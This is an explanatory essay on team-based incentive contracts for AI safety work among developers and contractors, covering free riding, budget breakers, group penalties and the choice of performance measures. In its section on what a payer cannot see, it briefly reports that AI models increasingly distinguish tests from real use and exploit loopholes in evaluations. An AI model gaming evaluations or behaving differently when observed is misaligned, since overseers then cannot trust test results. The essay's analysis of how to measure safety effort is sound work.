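# Team-based incentive contracts for safety effort among AI developers and contractors

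## Safety effort, hidden action and the contracts that pay for it

A team-based incentive contract pays or penalises each member of a group according to what the group achieves together. The economic theory of such contracts goes back at least to Bengt Holmström's 1982 paper "Moral Hazard in Teams", which, as the website Social Science Space recounts, extended his earlier work on a single employee to teams whose members each contribute effort. AI safety raises the same problem when several firms, or several units of one firm, build an AI system together. Each bears the cost of its own safety work, all share the benefit, and none can fully see how much effort the others made.

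Suppose a developer about to release a new model has hired an outside firm to test it for dangerous abilities and rents computers from a cloud provider to run it. The developer can save money by delaying the repair of a fault that appears in one conversation in ten thousand. The testing firm can rerun last year's test questions instead of paying specialists to spend two weeks trying to get past the model's safeguards. The cloud provider can skip checking that the test machines have no route to the internet. Each firm keeps the whole saving from its own omission. If something then goes wrong, the damage affects all three firms and people who have no contract with any of them, and it may be impossible to establish afterwards whose omission mattered.

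The case is invented, but it involves ordinary kinds of work. *Safety effort* means costly work that lowers the chance or severity of harm from an AI system: testing, securing test environments, fixing faults and reporting problems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes similar work in current practice, including deliberate attempts to break a model's safeguards, evaluations for dangerous capabilities, security controls, monitoring after release and incident reporting. Most of this work remains voluntary.

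### What a payer cannot see

A payer can count invoices, hours and test questions, but it has much more trouble telling whether the specialists were trying. Bengio and colleagues also report that AI models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A clean report may therefore come from careful testing of a safe model, or from careless or even careful testing of a dangerous one. Outside checks offer limited help, because few outsiders have assessed whether developers keep to their own published safety frameworks, and no standardised external audit exists.

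Even if the payer could observe effort, that would not be enough to enforce a contract that requires it. Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo (2016), in *Moral Hazard*, a review of the theory, emphasize whether effort can be verified, because a promise to work hard is worthless as a contract term if no court could tell whether it had been broken. An engineer at the developer may know that the testing firm put in little effort, but unless she can prove it, the payer cannot enforce a clause that says "test thoroughly" and has to pay for results instead.

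The *principal* sets the contract and pays under it. The principal might be a company's board, a lead developer, a customer or a government. A *party* is a person, unit or firm whose effort the contract is meant to raise. (Economists call the party the "agent", but in AI that word now usually means a system that acts on its own.) In the opening case, the developer is the principal when it pays the testing firm, but a government buying the finished system could be the principal for all three.

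*Moral hazard* occurs when a party puts in too little effort because its effort is hidden and others get much of the benefit. The phrase reportedly comes from nineteenth-century fire insurers, who used it to separate policyholders' carelessness from lightning and short circuits. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) describes it more simply as people working less hard on someone else's project than they would on their own. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) distinguishes moral hazard, which involves hidden action during the work, from what economists call adverse selection, which involves hidden information about the party beforehand. Hiring a testing firm that was never competent is an example of adverse selection.

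### The contract with one party

This model covers the testing firm alone. The principal cannot pay for effort, so it pays for a good result that effort makes more likely, such as six months after release without a serious fault of the kind testing should catch. Effort costs the firm c and raises the probability of a good result from q0 to q1. The principal pays a bonus b after a good result and nothing otherwise. Both sides care only about their average gain.

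If the firm makes the effort it expects q1·b − c. If it withholds the effort it expects q0·b. It will work only if the first amount is at least as large as the second:

q1·b − c ≥ q0·b, and therefore b ≥ c/(q1 − q0).

A contract satisfies the *incentive constraint* if a party gains at least as much by making the effort as by withholding it. The smallest bonus that does this equals the cost of the effort divided by the amount the effort raises the probability of earning the bonus.

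Suppose the safety work costs c = 1 (a million dollars, say), and the firm earns the bonus with probability q1 = 0.8 if it does the work and q0 = 0.5 if it doesn't. The bonus must be at least 1/0.3, or about 3.33, for the firm to choose to do the work. At that minimum, the firm's expected pay is 2.67, which leaves a generous margin of 1.67 after the cost of the work. The margin is this large because the firm could also expect 1.67 by doing nothing and collecting the bonus half the time. Any contract that gets the work done has to leave the firm at least as well off as doing nothing would.

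A principal who could impose penalties could pay the firm less. The firm's incentive comes from the gap of 3.33 between its pay after a good result and its pay after a bad one, and the principal can lower both payments equally without changing that gap. How far the payments can fall depends on *limited liability*, a limit on what a party can be made to lose, set by law, by contract or by its assets. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, put the floor on payments at zero, the usual convention. The table uses the same numbers as above with three different floors.

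| Most the party can lose | Pay after a good result | Pay after a bad result | Expected pay | Surplus after the cost of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.33 | 0 | 2.67 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 2.33 | −1 | 1.67 | 0.67 |
| 1.67 | 1.67 | −1.67 | 1.00 | 0 |

In the last row, the principal pays exactly what the work costs, so being unable to observe effort adds no expense. A small testing firm with few assets is closer to the top row.

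The surplus is more than a transfer from one company to another, because it changes what the principal is willing to buy. Suppose a good result is worth V to the principal. Effort adds 0.3 to the chance of getting it and costs 1, so the work is worth doing whenever V exceeds 3.33. But a principal facing the zero floor pays 2.67 for the effort and could pay nothing and go without. It buys the effort only if 0.3·V is at least 2.67, which means V of about 8.9 or more. For every value in between, a perfectly rational principal turns down safety work that is worth more than it costs. (And V here is only the principal's own stake. Harm to outsiders does not enter it unless a law or another contract puts it there.)

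The firm also has to agree to the deal. The *participation constraint* requires that a party be at least as well off under the contract as with its best alternative. In the table, that alternative is worth nothing. If the testing firm could instead net 2 after costs by working for another client, the bonus of 3.33 would still motivate it once hired, but it would not sign. Adding a flat fee of 0.33 solves this. The firm receives the fee whether the result is good or bad, so the fee has no effect on effort. A flat fee alone fails for the same reason, since a party whose pay never varies does best by choosing the cheapest level of effort.

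### What the formula needs

In AI safety, q1 − q0 may be small because serious incidents are rare even when people are careless, so "nothing went wrong" may be likely with or without effort. If effort raises the chance of a good result from 0.94 to 0.99, the bonus needed to motivate work costing 1 rises to 20, and the principal expects to pay 19.8.

Overestimating the effect of effort can also cost the principal money. If the principal believes safety effort raises the firm's chance of earning the reward by 0.3, it might offer a reward of 3.33. But if effort really raises that chance only from 0.5 to 0.7, it adds just 0.67 to the firm's expected reward and costs the firm 1. The firm therefore makes no effort, and the principal still pays the reward half the time. These probabilities would probably be hard to estimate to one decimal place for a new kind of model.

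If effort does not change the probability of a good result, no bonus is large enough to induce it. Dütting and colleagues give the general condition, which Hermalin and Katz proved in 1991, that a contract based on results cannot induce an action if another action, or a mix of actions, costs the agent less on average and produces the same results with the same probabilities. For example, if the testing firm gets a clean report exactly as often by rerunning last year's questions as by doing two weeks of skilled probing, no payment tied to clean reports will induce it to do the probing. The principal needs a different measure.

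The best contract becomes harder to understand as the number of possible results grows. With only two levels of effort and payments that can't fall below zero, the cheapest contract pays only for the result whose probability rises by the largest proportion when the party works. With more levels of effort, the best contract may even pay less for a better result, and it can be sensitive to small errors in the estimated probabilities. Many real contracts simply pay a fixed share of the proceeds. In the survey's running example, which has three actions and three results, the best fixed share leaves the principal with 3, compared with 3.5 under the best contract of any kind. Giving up half a unit seems reasonable for a contract that everyone can understand, though the loss is larger in other examples.

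All these calculations assume that the party does not mind risk, so they understate the pay needed when it does. A party that minds risk will want extra pay for accepting an uncertain bonus, and Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo treat the balance between motivating such a party and protecting it from luck as one of the basic trade-offs of the field. Their parties can be institutions as well as people, such as a bank and its regulator, so the reasoning so far also applies to a testing firm. A large cloud provider can probably absorb a lost bonus that would put a ten-person testing firm out of business.

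### Paying for one's own result, the group's, or the difference

When a contract covers several parties, the principal has to decide whose results affect whose pay. An *individual contract* pays each party only according to its own measured result. For example, the cloud provider's bonus might depend on whether an inspector finds its test machines properly sealed. A *team-based contract* pays or penalises each party according to the group's result. All three firms could be paid if the release goes six months without a serious incident. A *relative contract* pays a party more when it does better than the others. In an example from Social Science Space, a chief executive's pay depends on how the company's share price compares with its competitors'.

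If the only thing anyone can observe is whether the release as a whole went well, pay has to depend on that shared result, because individual performance can't be measured or compared. *Multi-Agent Contracts* (Dütting, Ezra and colleagues, 2022) studies this situation. The formula is similar to the one for a single party. Each party's smallest sufficient bonus is its own cost divided by the difference its effort makes to the chance of success, given that the other chosen parties are working. But having several parties adds two complications. A party may do less because the group's reward depends only partly on its own effort (*free riding*), and it may care how its pay compares with everyone else's (*inequity aversion*).

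### The developer as a single decision-maker

Firm-level economic models of AI safety tend to leave all this out by treating a developer as one decision-maker. One example is *Ethical AI Systems and Shared Accountability*, a short paper by Yoo and Giannetti for an Italian workshop in November 2024. In its model, the user of an AI system is the principal and the developer is the only agent. The developer chooses between high and low "ethical alignment". High alignment costs the developer more and tends to bring the user larger benefits. The user can observe these benefits, but they also depend on luck.

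If the user could observe the level of alignment, the contract would name the level and pay a fixed amount for it. Yoo and Giannetti show that when the user cannot observe it, a developer who does not mind risk will still choose the same level, and both sides will do as well as before, if the developer receives the entire benefit and pays the user a fixed sum. Because the developer then gets the full benefit of better alignment and bears its full cost, it chooses the level the user would have wanted.

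Using the earlier numbers, suppose a good result is worth 10, a bad one 0, and the developer's alternative nothing. If the developer makes the effort, it expects 8 from the benefits and spends 1, so the user can charge it 7. The developer gains 2 after a good result and loses 8 after a bad one, while the user gets 7 either way. This works only if the developer can absorb the loss, and the model puts no floor under what it can lose. With the zero floor from before, the user would have to use the bonus of 3.33 and would keep only 5.33 on average. The missing floor may not matter much for a chatbot that gives poor advice, but it matters a great deal for a harm larger than the developer's assets, especially because the benefits in the model belong to the user and the model does not separately account for damage to anyone else.

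Yoo and Giannetti acknowledge that their model assumes developers are fully rational and respond predictably to incentives, and they suggest models with several principals as future work. For the opening case, the more pressing gap is that the model treats everyone who does the work as a single developer, which leaves out three arrangements.

One setting is a single developer. The people who train a model, test it and secure the servers have separate budgets and deadlines, and a board that wants a safe release has to motivate each unit. Another is a developer and its contractors, as in the opening case, where companies with separate balance sheets contribute to one product and a contract can move money between them after a failure. A third is a group of rival developers, who build different systems and compete for the same customers but may share the consequences of each other's accidents,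 for instance through lost public trust or a new law that binds them all. Rivals have no common employer, so someone has to find or create a principal before there can be a contract.

Very little of the literature addresses team-based safety contracts in any of these settings. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) raises moral hazard in teams as a question for firms that put AI agents to work beside people. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* tests whether language models working as a team follow the pattern Holmström predicted, so it concerns the behaviour of AI systems rather than the companies that build them. *Fair Team Contracts* (2025) adds fairness among team members to the general theory of joint projects. As of October 2026, there appears to be no published trial of a team-based contract for safety effort among AI developers or their contractors. This is only weak evidence that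 no such contracts are in use, because companies rarely publish their contracts.

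## Finding out how strongly the parties will free-ride

With no trials of such contracts to consult, a principal has to estimate from theory how much safety effort it will lose by paying a group for a shared result. Much of that theory starts from a theorem in Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). If a group divides exactly what it produces among its members, and nobody can see how much each member did, then no rule for dividing the proceeds gives every member an incentive to put in the efficient amount of effort. That is the amount at which the burden of a little more effort would equal the value it added.

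### Why no division of the proceeds works

For example, when pay rises smoothly with the result, a party keeps adding effort until the last bit costs as much as it adds to the party's own pay. It stops at the efficient amount only if it receives the whole of every extra dollar the group earns. With four parties, the group would have to pay out four dollars for each extra dollar it earned.

This argument doesn't cover a rule with sudden jumps in it, so Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, calls it a "fake proof" and then gives a longer one. Suppose all four parties are making the efficient effort, and then one cuts back just enough to lower the result by a dollar. At the efficient point, producing the last dollar of result takes about a dollar's worth of effort, so that party saves about a dollar. Because any of the four could have done it, the contract has to cut everyone's pay by about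 a dollar to deter them all, or four dollars in total. But the group divides exactly what it produces, so total pay can fall by only one dollar.

Suppose four parties each choose how much effort to make. Each unit of effort produces 10, and a party's cost is half the square of its own effort, so each extra unit costs more than the one before. The efficient effort is 10 each, which produces 400 at a total cost of 200 and leaves a net value of 200. If the four split the proceeds equally, a party receives only 2.5 of the 10 that an extra unit produces, so it stops at an effort of 2.5. The group then produces 100 at a total cost of 12.5, which leaves a net value of 87.5, or about 44% of the maximum.

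More generally, if the result is worth v times total effort, the efficient effort for each of n parties is v, but each makes an effort of only v/n. The group then gets (2n − 1)/n² of the maximum net value.

| Parties sharing equally | Effort, as a share of the efficient effort | Net value, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 75% |
| 3 | 33% | 56% |
| 4 | 25% | 44% |
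| 10 | 10% | 19% |

These percentages depend on how quickly the cost of effort rises. If the cost were a third of the cube of effort, four parties would each make half the efficient effort and the group would get 69% of the maximum. To estimate the figure for its own project, a principal needs to know how much more work a party does when its reward goes up, and there is probably little data on this for tasks like probing an AI model's safeguards. If half the benefit of the work goes to people outside the group, the four parties in the original example each make an effort of only 1.25 and achieve about 23% of the maximum, counting the outsiders' benefit. However, the economic model includes only money and effort, and engineers who would be ashamed to release a dangerous system may well do more than it predicts.

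The theorem applies directly to a joint venture whose members are paid from its revenue. It applies less directly to safety, because preventing an accident produces no revenue to divide. A safety contract usually has to divide money that someone has set aside, and much depends on who gets that money if the group fails.

### A penalty for the whole group

Holmström's remedy is to let the group receive less than it produces. In the example, the contract sets a target of 400. It pays each party 100 if the group reaches the target and nothing if the group falls short, even by 1. A party that does its part nets 50 after its costs. If it eases off from 10 to 9.9, it saves about 1 and loses 100. If it does nothing, it nets 0. So as long as the other three do their part, the fourth gains by doing the same. Any bonus above 50 would work, since it would cover the cost of the effort. *Further Topics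 in Moral Hazard* (Rasmusen, 2005) attributes the result to the sudden drop in pay, which makes every party decisive.

But if the group falls short, it has still produced something, perhaps 399, and the members would much rather share that than throw it away. If they expect to share it, the penalty deters no one. So an outsider has to be entitled to the forfeited money. Economists call this outsider a *budget breaker*, because payments to the group no longer have to add up to what the group produced. Holmström gave the principal this role and suggested that it gives firms whose owners are partly separate from their workers an advantage over partnerships.

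In an AI project, the budget breaker could be an investor, a customer, a government or a foundation. If the contract works as intended, the budget breaker never collects a forfeit.

### The budget breaker's interest in failure

A budget breaker who gets more money when the group fails has a reason to cause the failure. Eswaran and Kotwal (1984) raised this objection in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking*, soon after Holmström's paper appeared. In the example, the budget breaker could offer one party 101 to cut its effort from 10 to 9.9. The group would then produce 399 and miss the target. The budget breaker would collect the 399, pay the bribe and keep 298. The bribed party would net about 52, slightly more than the 50 it could earn honestly, and the other three would each have spent 50 on effort for nothing. Eswaran and Kotwal suggest that this danger explains why active monitoring is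 much more common than group penalties, even though monitoring uses resources that a penalty would save.

Several economists have tried to make budget breaking work despite this kind of cheating. Gaynor (1989), in *The presence of moral hazard in budget breaking*, worked out when the cheating is possible and designed a payment scheme for the principal that removes the incentive for it. Baliga and Sjöström (2009), in *Contracting with Third Parties*, added a whistle-blowing clause that lets the budget breaker privately report a conspiracy to whoever supervises the contract, such as an arbitrator, who then punishes the other conspirator. A party that expects to be reported has no reason to take the bribe.

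This defence depends on secrecy. Bull (2009), in *Third-Party Budget Breakers and Side Contracting in Team Production*, assumed that a side agreement could depend on the same messages that the arbitrator receives. The conspirators can then make the bribe conditional on silence, and adding a budget breaker achieves nothing that the group couldn't have achieved alone. Bull found that the budget breaker is also useless if the side agreement can depend on the payments made under the main contract. That seems quite likely between companies, since a large forfeit will show up in somebody's accounts. But Baliga and Sjöström note that real side contracts may be illegal and so harder to enforce. A court seems unlikely to order a company to pay a promised bribe for sabotaged safety work, so the conspirators would have to trust each other.

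A principal can also reduce the temptation by setting smaller bonuses. The budget breaker gains from a near miss roughly the bonuses of the parties it does not have to bribe, which in the example is 300 if the bonuses are 100 and 180 if they are 60. A budget breaker that would lose more than that from the failure itself has no reason to arrange one. This works better when the failure is a serious accident than when it is a target the group can narrowly miss without hurting anyone.

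The four candidates differ a good deal on this point. An investor in the developer would lose money on its shares after a serious accident, which is reassuring, but it may also sit on the board and influence the testing budget. A customer can hold back part of the price and would also suffer from an unsafe system. However, it often decides for itself whether the system has passed, and a customer short of cash could find reasons to fail it. A government can fine the whole group, but it may be reluctant to punish companies it depends on. That is a greater danger than temptation, since officials don't keep the fine. A foundation could offer a prize and spend the money on something else if the group missed the target. It would have little influence over the work and would probably want it to succeed, but few foundations could offer enough for a leading AI developer to notice.

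### Other ways the penalty can fail

Even an honest budget breaker may decide not to punish the parties. Once the result is known, they have already made or withheld their effort, so punishing them changes nothing about this project. If the punishment were to destroy what the group had produced, everyone would gain by cancelling the contract. Baliga and Sjöström point out that a fine avoids this problem because it transfers money, and whoever receives it would lose by giving it back. That is a good answer for a single project, but in practice a customer may need the developer to repair the system that has just failed, and may rather keep the developer solvent than collect the fine.

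The penalty doesn't guarantee that anyone works, either. A party that expects the other three to do nothing would have to make the whole effort of 40 itself, at a cost of 800, to earn a bonus of 100. Everyone doing nothing is therefore also an equilibrium, meaning that no party can gain by changing only its own effort. With bonuses of 100, there is another equilibrium in which three parties each make an effort of 13.3, at a cost of 89, while the fourth does nothing and still collects its 100. A bonus only slightly above 50 rules out this second equilibrium, because no party would then do much more than its share. No division of the 400 rules out the first, because even the whole 400 would not cover one party's cost of 800. Unequal bonuses can rule it out in other projects, where each party that works raises the chance of success. Economists have used laboratory experiments to see what real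 groups do.

Luck is probably the most serious problem for safety contracts. In the example, effort alone determines the result. Rasmusen shows in the textbook chapter that free riding returns if chance also affects the result, or if the parties do not know exactly where the target lies, because a small drop in effort then only slightly lowers the chance of earning the bonus.

Suppose luck can raise or lower the result by up to 200, with every amount equally likely, and the target is close to what the group can expect to achieve. Another unit of effort adds 10 to the result, which raises the chance of reaching the target by 2.5 percentage points. With a bonus of 100, that increase is worth 2.5, so each party stops at an effort of 2.5, the same as under equal sharing.

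Bonuses of 400 would restore the efficient effort if the principal also set the target at 400. The group would reach that target half the time, so the four bonuses would cost 800 on average for a result worth 400. The principal could recover the difference by charging each party 100 to take part, if they can all afford to lose it, which the small testing firm from the opening case might not.

### Doing without a budget breaker

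The calculations so far assume that the parties care only about their average gain. *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) showed that a group can sometimes reach the efficient effort while keeping all its money, but only if its members dislike risk strongly enough or can lose enough. Dislike of risk usually makes contracts more expensive, but here it helps because the group can use a lottery to punish its members.

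Suppose each of the four parties can lose up to 100, and the group produces 399 when it should have produced 400. Under what Rasmusen calls a "scapegoat" contract, the group picks one party at random, takes 100 from it and gives the other three about 166 each. Under a "massacre" contract, it takes 100 from each of three parties and gives the fourth all 699. The average payment is just under 100 in both cases, the same as under equal sharing. A party that cared only about its average payment would shirk as before, but one that hates risk would work hard to avoid a three-in-four chance of losing 100. Rasmusen proves that the massacre contract can produce the efficient effort if any contract that keeps all the money in the group can, because the massacre contract exposes a shirker to the most risk.

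After a bad result, all the parties might prefer to cancel the lottery. Rasmusen therefore suggests holding it immediately, or even before anyone knows the result, because the winners will insist on the lottery's outcome once they know they have won.

A contract that punishes all but one randomly chosen member of the group would be strange for AI safety. Rasmusen calls the absence of luck a major weakness of the model, because with luck the group would sometimes punish members even though everybody had worked hard. Large companies also have less reason than individuals to fear such a lottery. And a board might struggle to explain why it had agreed to pay for another firm's mistake while a third firm, picked at random, received the money.

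Some groups can reach or approach the efficient result without an outsider or a lottery. *Efficient and nearly efficient partnerships* (Legros and Matthews, 1993) shows that many partnerships can get close to it if one partner occasionally takes an inefficient action on purpose. How close they get depends on how much the partners can afford to lose. It also shows that many partnerships can be fully efficient, including most whose members choose from a limited list of actions. For example, if the testing firm's only possible omission lowers the result by 3 and the cloud provider's lowers it by 5, the size of the shortfall shows which firm was responsible, and the contract can make it compensate the others.

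Observing several separate results can also help. *Joint Production in Teams* gives a condition under which a group can almost always reach efficiency while dividing exactly what it produces. The number of separate results the contract can use must be greater than the total number of choices the parties make, divided by one less than the number of parties. Four parties with one choice each therefore need at least two results, and four parties with three choices each need at least five.

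### How the parties' efforts combine

In the example, one party's effort can always substitute for another's, but much safety work is different. *System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian, 2004) models computer systems that several people build and maintain. In the paper, reliability can depend on their total effort, like a city wall whose strength reflects everyone's work; on the weakest effort, like a wall that is only as good as its lowest point; or on the best effort, like a set of walls of which only the highest matters.

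All three occur in AI safety. If several firms look for faults in a model and each tries different kinds of request, the number of faults they find depends roughly on their total effort. If three firms hold copies of the model's weights (the numbers needed to run it), a thief only has to break into the least secure firm, so security depends on the weakest effort. If several teams try to build a filter against the same attack and everyone can install whichever works best, only the best effort counts.

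Varian assumes that each party's cost per unit of effort is constant, which makes free riding on total effort even more extreme than in the example with rising costs. The party with the most to gain relative to its cost does all the work, even though another party might have done it at lower cost. Varian's solution is to fine the party with the lowest cost if the system fails, by an amount equal to everyone else's losses.

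Free riding can disappear when the result depends only on the lowest effort. Suppose the result in the four-party example is worth 40 for every unit of the lowest effort. The efficient effort is still 10 each. Under equal sharing, a party whose effort is the lowest gets 10 for each unit it adds, so if the others are at 10, it will go to 10 too. The parties need no penalty or budget breaker, because a party that does less lowers the whole result to its own level. Varian finds that this holds for any number of identical parties, and Legros and Matthews include this kind of production among their efficient partnerships.

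The parties could also all settle at 6, or at nothing, because nobody gains by doing more than the least careful party. Varian shows that they reach the best of these outcomes if they act in turn and each sees what the earlier ones did. Differences in cost are harder to deal with. If one of the four parties has twice the others' costs, it stops at 5 under equal sharing, and so do the others, although 8 would be best for the group. Adding parties tends to make such a system less reliable, because a newcomer may be less careful than any of the existing parties. Varian recommends a standard of care, with liability only for a party that falls below it. The standard also gives everyone the same level to aim for.

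When only the highest effort matters, having more than one party work is wasteful. If each unit of that effort is worth 40, one party should make an effort of 40 and the others should do nothing. If the four parties share the result equally, the one that works stops at 10 and nets 50, while each of the three idle parties nets 100, and the group again gets 44% of the maximum. The principal can fix this by making one party responsible and giving it the whole reward.

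*Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng 2005) shows that adding backups can make a system less reliable because of free riding. Suppose that reviewing a model costs 1, that a missed fault costs each reviewer 10, and that any single review will catch the fault. A lone reviewer always does the review. Two reviewers who behave alike and cannot see each other's work will each skip it one time in ten, because at that rate reviewing and skipping cost the same on average. Both then skip it one time in a hundred. With ten reviewers, all ten skip it about 8 times in a hundred.

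A principal can usually tell which case applies by asking whether the system would become safer if only the least careful party did more, and then asking the same about the most careful party.

| If only the least careful party did more | If only the most careful party did more | What safety depends on | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | Safer | Total effort | A group penalty, or separate measures of the result |
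| Safer | No change | Weakest effort | A common standard of care, and help for the party with the highest costs |
| No change | Safer | Best effort | One responsible party with the whole reward |

The answers may differ across parts of one project. In the opening case, the developer and the testing firm both help to find faults, so their efforts roughly add up. But if the cloud provider leaves a test machine connected to the internet, the other two cannot fix that by testing more.

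## Choosing what the reward depends on

A contract has to tie pay to something that people can count or check, because it can't pay for safety as such. Some kinds of safety work are much easier to check than others. A good measure changes a lot when the parties work harder and is difficult to improve in any other way. AI projects have four obvious candidate measures.

| Measure | What it reveals about effort | How a party can game it |
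|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents | Very little in any one year, because most careless projects have none | Hide the incident, or argue that it wasn't serious |
| Near misses and reported faults | More, because they are commoner, but a high count can mean careless work or a careful search | Stay silent if low counts pay, or file trivial reports if high counts pay |
| Completed safety tasks | Whether someone did the work, but not how well | Do the easiest version of each task |
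| Independent inspection | The condition of whatever the inspector looked at | Prepare for an expected visit, influence the inspector, or neglect what nobody inspects |

### Why accidents are a poor guide to effort

Suppose safety work cuts the yearly chance of a serious incident from 4% to 2%. This halves the risk but raises the chance of an incident-free year only from 96% to 98%. A party that did nothing would therefore still collect a bonus for incident-free years 96% of the time. The smallest bonus that motivates the work is its cost divided by the 0.02 difference, or 50 times the cost. If the work costs $1 million, the principal has to offer $50 million and expects to pay $49 million.

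As with the testing firm, a penalty would bring expected pay down to the $1 million that the work costs. The principal could pay the party $2 million after a year without an incident and take $48 million from it after a year with one. But few testing firms could afford to lose $48 million, and a clause that only reduces a contractor's fee can take no more than the fee.

The principal will also struggle to find out whether the work has any effect. Suppose it compares projects that do the work with projects that don't. It wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference and accepts a 5% risk of seeing one where none exists. The usual approximation for the number of project-years it needs in each group is

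n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.04 × 0.96 + 0.02 × 0.98) / (0.04 − 0.02)²,

or about 1,140. With 50 projects in each group, the study would take 23 years, and the AI systems at the end of it would have little in common with those at the beginning.

Suppose the principal instead pays for passing a safety test. A party passes 90% of the time if it does the work and 60% of the time if it doesn't.

| | A year without a serious incident | Passing the test |
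|---|---|---|
| Chance with effort | 98% | 90% |
| Chance without effort | 96% | 60% |
| Smallest bonus, if effort costs 1 | 50 | 3.33 |
| Expected pay | 49 | 3 |
| Observations needed in each group | About 1,140 | About 30 |

The test measures effort far better, but the effort may go into the wrong thing. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a review for Congress by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), opens with the BP refinery in Texas City, where an explosion killed 15 workers in 2005. The refinery tied workers' bonuses to low rates of injury and illness. GAO does not claim that the bonuses caused the explosion, but a low count of cuts and sprains is weak evidence that a refinery won't blow up. Similarly, a chatbot that rarely gives offensive answers may still run on servers that a thief could easily break into.

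### When a second measure helps

A principal can base pay on several measures at once. In *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979), Holmström showed that an extra measure improves a contract if it adds information about effort that the other measures don't provide, a result known as the *informativeness principle*. It also implies that the contract should leave out a measure that adds only noise, because the noise would make pay riskier without adding information about effort.

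For example, the principal could pay the bonus only if the party passes the test and also has no serious incident that year. If chance affects the two results independently, a party that works earns the bonus 88.2% of the time and a party that doesn't earns it 57.6% of the time. The smallest bonus falls from 3.33 to 3.27 and expected pay falls from 3 to 2.88. The incident record is informative, but using it saves the principal only 4% and gives the party a reason to hide incidents. A second test of the same quality would save much more. If the party has to pass both tests, expected pay falls from 3 to 1.8, as long as the tests are independent. The saving is smaller if they use the same questions.

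A measure can be informative even if the party has no influence over it. Suppose someone publishes a new way of getting past AI models' safeguards, and test results fall that month at every project. A principal that looks at only one project might conclude that the parties there had stopped trying. If it also looks at the other projects, it can see that they all had the same bad luck. This is the main argument for a relative contract.

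The more luck two projects share, the more a comparison helps. If their results have equal variance (the usual measure of how much luck moves a result) and a correlation of ρ, the best comparison subtracts ρ times the other project's result, which removes a fraction ρ² of the variance. That is 64% at a correlation of 0.8 but only 4% at 0.2, which probably isn't worth complicating the contract for.

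Reducing luck also allows a smaller bonus. In the earlier example with four parties and a target of 400, luck of up to 200 in either direction raised the necessary bonus from 100 to 400 each. If comparison with similar projects reduced that luck to 50 either way, a bonus of 100 each would again be just enough.

A relative contract is risky for safety work because a party gains when the others do badly. A testing firm that discovers a new attack could improve its ranking by not telling the other firms, leaving their models vulnerable. Comparing whole projects removes this incentive within each project, since its members still succeed or fail together, but it gives them a reason to withhold warnings from other projects. A principal could instead benchmark against projects outside the contract, whose owners neither gain nor lose from the comparison.

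### Paying for speed when safety is hard to measure

Most parties also have work besides safety. An engineer can spend an afternoon making a model faster or looking for faults in it. A benchmark will show the gain in speed by evening, but a fault nobody looked for may not cause trouble for a year.

Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). If spending time on one task makes it harder to spend time on another, raising the pay for one draws effort away from the other. In the extreme case, where the party doesn't care which task it works on, it puts all its hours into whichever pays more per hour. The principal can then get work on both tasks only by paying the same rate for each.

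Suppose an hour of capability work or safety work is worth 1 to the principal, which needs some of each. The measure of each task equals the hours worked on it plus luck. In suitable units, t hours of work in total cost the party t²/2, and bearing risk costs it half the variance of its pay. The best rate of pay per measured hour is then 1/(1 + v), where v is the total variance of luck in the measures that affect pay. If the party worked only on capability and the variance of that measure were 0.25, the best rate would be 0.8. With safety work added, whose measure has a variance of 3.75, the total variance is 4 and the best rate for both tasks falls to 0.2, a quarter of the earlier rate for capability, even though the principal can measure capability as well as before.

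If the principal can't measure safety at all, it may do best to pay a flat wage and ask for a sensible balance of speed and safety. This depends on people doing a fair amount of work without a bonus. Holmström and Milgrom allow for that, though the simple model of the testing firm did not, and it seems a reasonable assumption about many engineers. The principal can also give the safety work to people whose pay does not depend on speed. The conflict can also disappear when one kind of work makes the other easier. For example, better records of what a model does help engineers improve its performance as well as find its faults.

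Ordinary companies provide some evidence of this effect. Ozel and Caskey (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, found that companies that met or just beat stock analysts' earnings forecasts had higher injury rates than companies that missed or comfortably beat them. The difference was associated with heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending. UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings* puts the increase at 5% to 15% in the periods of greatest pressure. This is a correlation, and an earnings forecast is not a bonus contract. But it is what the theory predicts when managers have a precise target for profit and a vague one for safety. Equity pay at AI developers could create similar pressure.

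### Group bonuses and hidden injuries

A group bonus for a low count of reported faults also gives engineers a reason to want their colleagues to keep quiet about mistakes. An engineer who reports her own mistake loses the bonus for the whole team, whereas under an individual contract she would lose only her own. GAO interviewed more than 50 experts and officials about similar bonuses for low injury rates, and several thought the bonuses discouraged workers from reporting injuries. They expected the pressure to be greater when one injury cost a whole team its reward.

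Such bonuses were fairly common. GAO estimated that 22% of American manufacturers had them in 2010, including 45% of those with at least 250 workers. Among manufacturers that did contract work, 38% of those whose potential customers had asked for their injury rates had such bonuses, compared with 13% of those whose customers hadn't asked. An AI developer that chooses contractors by their incident counts could easily encourage them to offer similar bonuses.

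The direct evidence that these bonuses suppress reporting is weaker than the experts' confidence suggests. GAO found only one study that tested this, a survey of nurses. It found no effect, but it relied on the nurses' impressions of how often people reported injuries. Unreported injuries are hard to count because researchers usually can't see workers' medical records.

A later survey points in the opposite direction. Lipscomb, Nolan and colleagues (2013), in *Safety, Incentives, and the Reporting of Work-Related Injuries Among Union Carpenters*, questioned 1,020 apprentices. On sites that rewarded groups for low injury counts, 57% of apprentices said that workers reported all or most injuries, compared with 46% on other sites. Discipline was much more clearly associated with underreporting, as only 24% gave that answer on sites that disciplined injured workers, compared with 48% elsewhere.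 The sites with group rewards may have been better run, and apprentices can't count injuries that their colleagues hid from them. Still, the survey doesn't support the claim that group rewards generally suppress reporting, and it suggests that a principal should worry at least as much about punishment.

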